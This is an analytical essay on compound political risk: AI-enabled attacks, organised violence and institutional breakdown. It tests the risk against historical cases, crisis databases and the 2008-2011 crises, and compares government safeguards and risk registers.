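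Averaging experts' answers can hide their most important disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the chance of I, given both A and E, at 5 per cent and another puts it at 75 per cent. The average is 40 per cent, which neither expert believes. If the chance of A and E together is 2 per cent, the chance of all three events is 0.1 per cent on the first estimate and 1.5 per cent on the second. The first expert may expect the attacks to unite the country, while the second may expect a president to use them as a pretext for staying in office. The analyst can look for evidence on both possibilities.

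## Checking the analysis against history

Some past attacks have united a country, while leaders have exploited others. When the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped the former Italian prime minister Aldo Moro in March 1978, nearly every party in parliament backed the government, including the Communists. But the day after a fire gutted the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government used it as a pretext to suspend civil liberties. An analyst who picks her examples freely can support either prediction, so she needs to set a rule for choosing cases before she looks at how they ended.

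### Choosing the cases

Suppose that 100 countries have mass unemployment and armed groups on the streets, and that 10 of them break down. A historian who studies only those 10 will find both conditions every time and may conclude that the combination usually causes breakdown, although 90 per cent of the countries with both conditions survived. This mistake is called selection bias, and it can also make a country look safer than it is. The United States has survived every crisis since the Civil War, so testing the perfect-storm claim only on that period can understate the risk.

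A better rule is to select cases by their starting conditions. The analyst might list every democracy since 1918 in which organised groups killed people for political ends during a severe economic or political crisis. She might then write down what counts as each stress, and have one person record the conditions and another the outcomes.

The person recording the conditions should rely on documents from before the outcome, because people who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving readers different endings to an obscure nineteenth-century war. Weimar Germany shows why earlier documents matter. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, although the Nazis had lost two million votes in the November 1932 election and an editorial in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* had declared on New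 Year's Day that the state had beaten off their attack.

### Five cases on the same points

The table compares five well-known cases that vary in their conditions and outcomes. They are not a random sample, so the share that ended in breakdown is not evidence of how common breakdown is.

| Case | Stresses | Armed groups | New means of attack | State response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–1933 | Mass unemployment and a deadlocked parliament | The Nazi SA, with about 400,000 men, and Communist fighters | None that mattered | The president's advisers persuaded him to appoint Hitler | Dictatorship within months |
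| Italy's "Years of Lead", 1969 to the early 1980s | Inflation, strikes and distrust of the state | The Red Brigades and neo-fascist bombers | None that mattered | Most parties united against the Red Brigades, and courts reduced sentences for informers | About 400 deaths, but democracy survived |
| United States, 1970–1974 | The Vietnam War, inflation and the Watergate scandal | The Weather Underground and other small groups | Aircraft hijacking | Courts and Congress restrained the president | President Nixon resigned and his lawful successor took over |
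| Japan, 1995 | The Kobe earthquake and a weak economy | The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo | A nerve agent | Mass arrests, but no ban on the cult | At least 13 deaths on the Tokyo subway and no constitutional crisis |
| United States, 2020 to January 2021 | Covid-19, job losses and polarisation | Militias and the Proud Boys | Mass organising on social media | Judges, state officials and the vice-president refused to overturn the election | An attack on the Capitol, but the new president took office on time |

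Event E, organised violence that kills at least 25 people in a year, need not lead to institutional breakdown. In Italy, a single bomb at Bologna's railway station killed 85 people in August 1980, but the country's institutions did not break down. The United States of the early 1970s had far more bombings, about 2,500 in 18 months of 1971 and 1972 according to FBI figures, but few deaths.

Of the five cases, Nixon's is the closest to the part of event I that concerns the courts. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to hand over the tapes that incriminated him. He obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later. An open refusal lasting more than 30 days would have met the definition.

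Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether an unusual weapon can destabilise a country on its own. The cult had trained scientists, thousands of followers and far more money than most terrorist groups, and its leader prophesied an apocalyptic war. Yet Japan's government kept working normally after the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and in 1997 an official commission even refused to outlaw the cult. Japan was under some stress, since the Kobe earthquake had killed more than 6,000 people two months before the attack, but it had no large armed movement and no dispute over who should govern.

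In 2020 and 2021 the United States experienced mild versions of all three hazards. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had entered several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Armed extremists had plotted to kidnap Michigan's governor, and the president was trying to overturn an election. But the spies did not cut off any essential services and had no known effect on the election dispute, so the hazards coincided but did not all reinforce one another.

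None of the five cases combines a major attack on essential services with deadly organised violence and institutional breakdown. They can therefore test single links, such as whether violence weakens institutions, but not the most important number in the illustrative network, which is the chance of institutional breakdown after both kinds of attack.

Five cases are also too few to identify causes. Even if each of the four surviving states had faced a 30 per cent chance of breakdown, all four would have survived 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Five yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 32 ways, so many different explanations will fit five cases perfectly.

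### Larger historical datasets

Historians and social scientists have tried to overcome the small number of cases by building a database. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes CrisisDB, which covers 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age and grew out of Seshat, a larger databank about past societies. The researchers, who include Peter Turchin, started with about 250 cases and dropped those with too little data, according to a review of an early version, FJehn's *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024).

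For each case, the researchers record which outcomes occurred, such as a civil war, an epidemic, the assassination of a ruler or the loss of the capital. They add up 15 possible outcomes to get a severity score. They also record reforms, such as giving more people the vote.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "vast majority" of crises ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. According to Turchin, 75 per cent of past societies that showed his pattern of pressures went on to some form of state breakdown, including revolution or civil war (cited in Goldstone, 2023, *A review essay on End Times*). Goldstone says he is "anything but an objective reviewer" because he created the theory behind Turchin's work.

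These figures count crises that had any one of several outcomes, and some outcomes were much more common than others. FJehn reports that about half of the crises involved civil war but only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. Reading "75 per cent" as the chance that a country in crisis will collapse would therefore overstate that chance by a factor of about 15.

The figures also depend on which crises left a record, and chroniclers had less reason to write about those in which almost nothing happened. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some societies had all the usual pressures but stayed so calm that many historians don't consider those periods crises. Suppose, for illustration, that 126 of 168 recorded crises (75 per cent) were severe, and that another 168 mild ones left no trace. The true share of severe crises would then be 126 out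 of 336, or 37.5 per cent.

The finding most relevant to a perfect storm is that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that there is no "typical" crisis. If civil war made epidemics or assassinations much more likely, for instance, these outcomes should appear together more often than expected by chance. The finding is therefore evidence against strong causal links between outcomes, but not against a common driver, because the database contains only societies that were already under stress.

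But choosing only troubled periods can hide a real link. Imagine 1,000 periods, of which 100 have a civil war, 100 have an epidemic and 50 have both. The link is strong, because an epidemic occurs in 50 per cent of the periods with a civil war and about 6 per cent of the others. If a database included only the 150 periods with at least one of these, every period in it without a civil war would have an epidemic, so civil war would seem to make epidemics less likely. CrisisDB selects cases by signs of stress, not by these outcomes, so any such effect should be weaker. It could still hide part of a real link.

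### Criticism of the coding

Little is known about some of the cases in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* data. For the collapse of the Hohokam culture in North America around 1400, the researchers marked 17 of the 21 entries on outcomes and reforms "SU" ("suspected unknown") and only three destructive outcomes as present or probably present. The end of China's Western Han dynasty, when a regent poisoned the emperor and defeated several rebellions, also has three. In a simple count of destructive outcomes, the disappearance of a whole culture would therefore appear no worse than a palace takeover.

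Missing data have already caused serious problems for a different Seshat study. In 2019 Seshat researchers reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* explains that the researchers had treated the 61 per cent of entries on such gods that were "unknown" as evidence that the belief was absent. They later retracted the paper, but report in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that correcting the errors did not significantly change their main findings.

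Historians also expressed "serious concerns" about the databank's coding in *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (Slingerland and colleagues, 2020). The dispute was partly over how much of the work research assistants had done and how much experts had checked. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended their methods in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*.

None of this proves that CrisisDB contains the same errors. An analyst can check how much the unknowns matter by calculating each result twice, once counting every unknown as absent and once as present. If a conclusion holds both times, the unknowns can't overturn it.

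### The crises of 2008 to 2011

A detailed history is needed to show how one crisis led to another, because a database can show only which outcomes occur together. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt to trace such a chain. The title refers to a crisis in which several systems fail at about the same time because of shared or connected causes. In the paper's account, stresses first build up slowly within separate systems until they are more than each system can cope with. The systems then fail, and their combined damage spreads quickly through the networks that connect them.

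Their account begins with cheap credit and weak regulation, which led banks to buy securities whose risks they didn't understand. Cheap credit also fuelled growth in Asia, which raised demand for oil just as many older fields were declining. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 by mid-year. Petrol in the United States passed $4 a gallon in June, and people with long commutes and little money could no longer afford their homes. As they defaulted, securities based on their mortgages lost value. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks stopped trusting one another, world trade shrank, and the price of oil fell below $50.

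Expensive oil also raised the cost of growing food and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Grain stocks were already low, and Australia was in a long drought. Brazil, India, Vietnam and other countries banned some food exports to protect their own people, which pushed world prices higher. Riots broke out in dozens of poor countries. After drought and heat damaged its harvest in 2010, Russia banned grain exports, and prices rose above their 2008 level. That December an uprising began in Tunisia, and unrest spread to nearly ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa.

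The links in this chain are not equally well supported:

| Causal step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lending made banks fragile | Banks held large amounts of mortgage debt that borrowers could not repay | Strong |
| Expensive petrol caused mortgage defaults | House prices fell more, and foreclosures were more common, far from city centres | Moderate for some effect, weak for petrol as the main trigger |
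| Lehman's collapse spread panic | Banks and firms around the world stopped dealing with one another | Strong |
| Expensive oil raised food prices | Farms use fuel and fertiliser, and fuel crops compete for land | Strong for the direction, less certain for the size |
| Financial speculation raised food prices | Some studies find a large effect and others find little | Disputed |
| Export bans raised food prices further | Prices rose as major exporters withheld supplies | Fairly strong |
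| Expensive food triggered the uprisings of 2010–2011 | The timing fits, and people in poor countries spend much of their income on food | Suggestive |

The petrol step has a timing problem. Homer-Dixon and colleagues cite figures on distant suburbs, but these cover house prices in 2007, before petrol reached $4. American house prices began to fall in 2006, and the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008. Expensive petrol may have made the mortgage crisis worse, but petrol prices in June 2008 can't have started it. The researchers accept that there is no consensus about the trigger.

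Many countries faced the same world food prices as Tunisia and Egypt without a revolt. Tunisians and Egyptians were also angry about corruption, unemployment and police brutality. Expensive food could explain the timing of the revolts, but not why they happened in those countries. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say only that expensive food was "likely a proximate trigger".

The same history also includes responses that reduced the danger. Major exporters grew 25 to 30 per cent more wheat and maize the year after the 2008 price rise, and central banks halted the financial collapse with trillions of dollars. Both responses were quick enough to help, although neither removed the underlying stresses.

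Homer-Dixon and colleagues also argue that crises of this kind are becoming more common, but their evidence is weakest for this claim. They use two examples, both from the same year and involving the same oil shock, to illustrate a pattern they had already described. They suggest that researchers could list every crisis of the past century and look for a trend, which would be a much better test.

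### What separated containment from collapse

Germany's republic survived a severe crisis in 1923 but fell in another in 1933, and powerful people behaved differently in the two. In 1923 it faced hyperinflation, French and Belgian troops in its industrial heartland, a Communist rising in Hamburg and Hitler's attempted coup in Munich. Bavaria's conservative leaders, who had their own plans against the government in Berlin, turned against Hitler overnight, and their police fired on his marchers. In 1933, conservatives around President Hindenburg helped Hitler into office because they thought they could control him.

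The other cases partly fit this pattern. Italy's Communists had good reason to exploit the state's weakness in 1978, but they defended the state. In January 2021 American leaders were divided, and 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject some of the election results. But the officials whose help Trump most needed to overturn the result, including Vice-President Mike Pence and Georgia's top election official, refused to give it. So the transfer of power required enough officials in the right positions to follow the law, but not a united elite.

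Hoyer and colleagues also stress elite cohesion, along with reducing inequality and building a more capable state. They base this on four crises that ended mildly, in early republican Rome, early nineteenth-century Britain, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era. In each, powerful people gave up some of their advantages. In fourteenth-century Egypt, by contrast, the Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague by building monuments to themselves, and civil war followed.

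But the researchers chose the four cases because they ended well, which creates selection bias in the other direction. Other societies may have tried similar reforms and failed. Hoyer and colleagues present the common factors as possible explanations, and their method can't support much more than that. Rome was also almost constantly at war and could give conquered land to poor citizens, an advantage few modern states would want to copy. Some of the successes didn't last. Similar tensions led to a century of intermittent civil war in Rome from 133 BCE, and Russia had revolutions in 1905 and 1917.

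Hoyer and colleagues point out that the elite unity that makes reform possible also helps elites suppress dissent. Unity is also hard to measure in retrospect, because a historian may call an elite united simply because the state survived. An analyst could avoid this circularity by counting, before the outcome is known, how many party leaders have publicly promised to accept the election result.

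The loyalty of security forces decided several cases, but its effect depends on what they are loyal to. Goldstone discusses Turchin's comparison of three former Soviet countries that had mass protests. In Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020, the army and officials stayed loyal and the governments survived. In Ukraine in 2014, they split and the president fled. If an American president refused to leave office, security forces loyal to him personally would cause event I, while forces loyal to the constitution would prevent it. Loyalty to a ruler doesn't always contain violence, either. Much of Syria's army stood by President Assad in 2011, and the civil war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people.

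In Italy, some officials worked against the investigations. Courts later convicted two military intelligence officers of misleading the inquiry into the Bologna bombing. The state survived anyway, so it didn't need every part of its security services to be loyal.

Economic recovery explains these outcomes less well. Germany introduced a stable currency in November 1923, after Hitler's coup had failed, so recovery can't explain why the coup collapsed, though it probably helped the republic through the next five years. The German economy was beginning to improve again by January 1933, but too late to save the republic. In the United States, Nixon left office peacefully in the middle of a recession.

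Luck is the hardest factor to measure. In 1923 police killed the man who was marching arm in arm with Hitler. In January 2021 the Oath Keepers had a store of guns at a hotel in Virginia, a few miles from the Capitol, but never sent for them. An analyst can treat such near misses as evidence that these events could have ended differently, and so avoid taking January 2021 as proof that American institutions would survive the same crisis every time.

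### Does AI make the past a poor guide?

People who think that AI breaks the historical pattern can point to its speed. Institutions often adapt to new weapons, but slowly. Hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, and airports began to search every passenger only in January 1973. Hijackings of American aircraft then almost stopped, although an agreement with Cuba to punish hijackers probably also helped. AI models took only about eight months in 2026 to go from first fully taking over the British AI Security Institute's small test network to defeating its hardest one. A response that took five years, as the response to hijacking did, would come several generations of AI too late.

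AI could also remove obstacles that limited earlier attackers. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit its own scientists, and its weapons still killed far fewer people than it had hoped. AI might help a similar group a great deal if Aum's main problem was a lack of expert advice, but the laboratory trial with novices suggested that AI might help much less if the problem was practical work.

In the American cases, and in Germany in 1923, containment depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. The most serious argument is that a president who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would need fewer people to agree with him, which would weaken the protection that the historical cases suggest is most important. For the United States before 2032, however, the law still requires human judges, election officials and military commanders to make the most important decisions.

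Homer-Dixon and colleagues give a broader reason, which doesn't depend on AI, for doubting that the past is a good guide. Societies used to recover with help from places the crisis had not reached, but a tightly connected world may have fewer such places. This concern applies more to a global catastrophe than to a disaster in one country.

However, people have often expected a new technology to make their societies ungovernable. Dynamite gave nineteenth-century anarchists a cheap and powerful weapon, and governments responded with controls on explosives and better police cooperation. The anarchists killed several heads of state but overthrew no major government. In Sarajevo in 1914, a man with a pistol carried out the assassination that led to a world war, and the political situation mattered far more than the novelty of the weapon.

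CrisisDB offers some support for this view. FJehn reports that severe crises were as likely in 1850 as in 1000 BCE, despite gunpowder, printing and many other inventions in between. If anything, crises in the past thousand years were slightly worse. Small crises from the distant past are less likely to have left a record, so severity may have risen more than the records suggest. The version of the database that FJehn reviewed stops around 1900, before nuclear weapons, computers and AI, so it can't show whether recent technology has changed the pattern.

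The argument from novelty is strongest for event A, because the number of successful attacks depends directly on what attackers and defenders can do with the newest tools. It is weaker for what happens after an attack, because officials will still have to decide whether to certify a result, and armed groups whether to fight, for reasons that people in 1933 or 1974 would recognise. An analyst can therefore give past cases little weight when estimating how often AI-enabled attacks will succeed, and more weight when estimating how institutions will respond.

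She can also give past cases less weight without ignoring them. Suppose a fair sample contains 20 comparable political crises, two of which ended in breakdown. If she adds half a case to each outcome, a method like the one used for rare attacks, she gets a chance of breakdown of 2.5/21, or 12 per cent. If she thinks AI has made each past case only half as informative, she counts them as 10 crises with one breakdown, and the estimate becomes 1.5/11, or 14 per cent. The estimate changes little, but its standard deviation grows from about 7 to 10 percentage points. If she also believes that AI makes breakdown more likely, she has to raise the estimate separately and give her reasons.

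## Using the analysis to choose safeguards

A single-hazard analysis compares safeguards by how much each one reduces AI-enabled attacks (A), organised armed violence (E) or institutional breakdown (I). A compound analysis also compares them by how much each one reduces the chance that all three happen, which is 0.91 per cent over five years in the illustrative network.

The table compares three illustrative options for the government. It could halve the chance of A, whether or not there is a long and unpopular war; halve the chance of the war, which is the common driver; or stop A and E from making institutional breakdown any more likely. The last column assumes, as before, that each event does 100 units of harm but that all three together do 1,000.

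| Safeguard | A | E | I | All three | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.91% | 32 |
| Halve the chance of A | 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.46% | 23 |
| Halve the chance of war | 7.5% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 0.46% | 22 |
| Stop A and E from causing I | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.36% | 28 |

The last option protects best against the combination, but it reduces the expected loss least because attacks and violence stay as likely as before. Halving the chance of A and halving the chance of war have almost the same effect on the combination. Preventing the war also makes each event less likely, and it avoids the harm of the war itself, which the table doesn't include.

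Cost and feasibility can change the ranking. Stopping A and E from causing I saves about half as many units as halving A, so it is better value if it costs less than half as much. Preventing the war may not be feasible, because another country may start it. If diplomacy lowered the chance of war only from 20 to 18 per cent, the joint probability would still be 0.82 per cent.

A safeguard's effect on the compound risk also depends on when it works. Suppose a cyber defence programme halves the chance of A in peacetime but does nothing in wartime, because the military needs the programme's staff. The overall chance of A falls from 10 to 8 per cent, but the chance of all three events falls only from 0.910 to 0.905 per cent, because almost all of that chance comes from futures with a war.

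### Preventing attacks and violence

AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can check who their customers are and close accounts. Refusals have been a weak barrier so far, and developers have little control over models that people download. Even if these measures worked perfectly, they would remove only the danger that AI adds. By the middle estimate, the country would still face about a 10 per cent chance of an equally harmful attack with older tools.

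Better cyber defence works against both kinds of attack. The British government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basics such as installing updates, make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. The figure also mostly reflects ordinary crime rather than a hostile government's attack on a power grid.

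Quick repairs can keep a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. A utility that has automated everything may no longer have enough people who can do that.

Focused deterrence is the best-tested method for reducing group violence. Police and community leaders warn a gang that the next shooting will bring penalties for the whole group, and offer help to members who want to leave. In a 2018 review of 24 evaluations, the criminologist Anthony Braga and his colleagues found a moderate reduction in crime, with smaller effects in the more rigorous studies. It is uncertain whether this method would work on extremists, who may see punishment as proof that their cause is just.

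States can also act against militias before anyone is killed. Lawyers at Georgetown University found that every American state restricts private military activity in its laws or constitution. After armed groups attended the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, the city and local residents sued them, and court orders barred them from returning as armed units. A city can therefore enforce such laws without mass arrests, but it's unclear from this case whether enforcement prevents killings, because the groups might have stayed away anyway.

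### Keeping an attack from becoming a constitutional crisis

New York City was holding a mayoral primary on the morning of 11 September 2001. The authorities stopped the vote and held it again two weeks later. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy cut off power to more than eight million homes and businesses eight days before a presidential election, and many still had no power on election day. New York let displaced people vote at other polling places, and New Jersey let them vote by email. The lawful winners took office on time in both cases.

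These cases are evidence that an election can survive a major disruption, but neither result was close enough for the disruption to become a pretext for rejecting it. Under New Jersey's improvised system, requests for email ballots overwhelmed some county offices, and security experts consider email voting unsafe, so the losing side in a close race would have had a reasonable complaint. Officials can avoid this by agreeing on emergency rules before anyone knows which side the rules will help.

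Paper ballots make a disputed count easier to settle. In 2020, officials in Georgia counted about five million presidential votes by hand and confirmed that Biden had won the state. Many of Trump's supporters still didn't believe it, so a recount may not persuade the losing side. But the hand count gave judges and officials solid grounds for refusing to overturn the result, which matters more for event I.

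Spare emergency capacity can keep a government from being overwhelmed by two simultaneous crises when it could handle either one separately. After Hurricane Sandy, tens of thousands of utility workers came from other parts of the country to help with repairs. That kind of help depends on other states having workers to spare. A hurricane hits one region, but a cyberattack on widely used software could cause blackouts in many states at once, and each would want to keep its own crews.

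### When safeguards cause harm

In August 1971 the government of Northern Ireland began imprisoning suspected IRA members without trial. Soldiers arrested about 340 people in the first raids, nearly all Catholics and many on outdated intelligence. The next year was the deadliest of the conflict, with nearly 500 deaths. Internment clearly failed to stop the violence, though it was only one cause of the increase. Violence was already rising when internment began, and the army's killing of unarmed protesters on Bloody Sunday in January 1972 also brought the IRA recruits.

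Surveillance has a mixed record. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, found no case in which the mass collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But it judged that another programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, had been valuable. Surveillance can also reduce the information the police receive. Relatives and neighbours often report plots, and they may stop if they think the police treat their whole community as suspects.

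An analyst can include such side effects in the comparison. Suppose a surveillance programme lowers the chance of A from 10 to 8 per cent. If A and institutional breakdown (I) do equal harm on their own, the programme does more harm than good once it raises the chance of I by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody can measure that increase precisely, but officials who propose the programme should have to explain why they expect it to be less than 2 points.

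Emergency powers carry a more direct risk, because the people who use them may also want to stay in office. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, asked to extend his term by three months. State legislators didn't agree, and his elected successor took over on time.

American law restricts emergency powers less than South Africa's constitution does. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency to protect the country's main power network, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). The grid does need protection, but a president can renew an emergency every year and veto a decision by Congress to end it. He must name the laws whose powers he is using, but he can add others later. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and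 every extension after the first needs a 60 per cent majority.

Governments also need options between doing nothing and declaring an emergency. The EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) makes this point about a proposed EU procedure for responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and disinformation. The procedure's success will depend partly on advance planning and a range of responses of increasing severity.

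Leaders can misuse the idea of compound risk. In the Council of the EU's *The Threats and Challenges We Face* (2026), European governments describe their main challenge as "managing cumulative and interacting shocks". Their example is a war that disrupts energy supplies, which raises prices and then feeds social tension and political fragmentation. That chain is plausible, but they attach no probabilities to it. A government that treats war, rising prices and protest as one crisis can present restrictions on protest as a defence against all three. Hitler's government used a single event, the Reichstag fire, in a similar way in 1933. One protection is to make officials identify which link in the chain a new power would weaken and say in advance what result would count as failure.

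### How governments assess combined threats

Britain's public risk assessment is detailed but mostly covers risks one at a time. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios". Judging by the numbering, the linked scenarios seem to be variants of one risk, such as tidal, river and surface-water flooding, rather than combinations of different risks. For each risk, officials plan for a "reasonable worst case" and place it in one of five likelihood bands.

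Nobody could calculate a useful joint probability from those bands, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, and the bands are wide. If three independent risks were all in the 5–25 per cent band, the chance of all three could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.6 per cent, even before accounting for common drivers.

*National Security*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026), says that British policy makers are "encouraged to identify both linked risks and compounding risks". They must provide evidence of how chronic risks, which are slow stresses such as climate change, worsen sudden emergencies. The 2026 National Risk Register has a new entry on interference in democracy, which includes attacks on election infrastructure and intimidation of voters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register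 with Cyber Warnings*. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says that the government is reviewing its method so that it can "consider multiple risk-scenarios", and that changes are due from 2027.

It is less clear whether the plans would work together. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government didn't fully understand how different sectors would respond to a solar storm, or even whether they would use general or specialised plans. If officials don't know this for one hazard, they can't rule out that responding to two at once would require the same people.

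In its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), the European Commission admitted that the EU had no integrated assessment of threats and their cascading effects, and promised to produce one. It also counted democratic processes among the vital functions that a society must protect in a crisis. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), the EU's Joint Research Centre has since studied 47 risks and found that their most common shared driver was geopolitical instability, followed by weak governance. In *An analysis of current and emerging risks*, Lentini, a researcher at the Centre, recommends acting on such drivers because each can contribute to several risks at once. The illustrative figures for preventing a war support her argument, provided that governments can change the driver.

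The United States has moved away from preparing for all hazards in the same way. According to the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), that approach "has reached the limit of its utility" because it suits isolated emergencies better than systemic disruption. The Trump administration instead wants targeted investments and more responsibility for the states. In March 2025 the White House ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, but the strategy, published 15 months later, still describes putting the register into practice as a future step.

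The diagnosis fits the problem of compound risk well, but the remedy may not. The administration wants to base decisions on "realistic assessments" rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Officials could easily dismiss a combination with a probability of about 1 per cent as speculative, even though it accounts for more than a quarter of the expected loss in the illustrative case (9.1 of 32 units).

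### Broad resilience or the largest single hazard

Broad resilience means preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and crowded hospitals. Britain does this with national stockpiles and expert response teams. The main argument for it is that nobody has to predict the cause correctly. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, by ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, suggests that a combination of threats may be more dangerous than any one of them.

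Uncertainty about the separate hazards strengthens this argument. The estimated ranges for A, E and I overlap too much for an analyst to say with confidence which hazard is most likely, so a government that spent everything on one might choose the wrong one.

People who prefer to work on the largest hazard can reply that most harm doesn't come from perfect storms. In the illustrative case, just over half of the expected loss comes from futures in which only one of the three events happens, even though the combination does 1,000 units of harm. Prevention can also stop a bombing from killing people or a president from refusing to leave office, which general preparations such as stockpiles and generators can't do.

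General measures can also be too small for a particular emergency. EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026) describes official advice on supplies for a 72-hour emergency. Those supplies would run out less than halfway through a week-long blackout, though they would let emergency crews spend the first three days helping people who had none.

A government can combine the two approaches by preparing in detail for a few representative cases. The European Commission has done this for health emergencies, according to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026). Its plans use five threats as "prototypes" for larger groups. Pandemic influenza, for example, represents diseases that spread through the air.

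American officials could use a ten-day blackout in two closely contested states in late October 2028 as their prototype scenario. They would have to decide in advance where people would vote, who would restore power to the counting centres before other sites, and which National Guard units would protect the count while others delivered fuel. Most of those decisions would also be useful after a hurricane.
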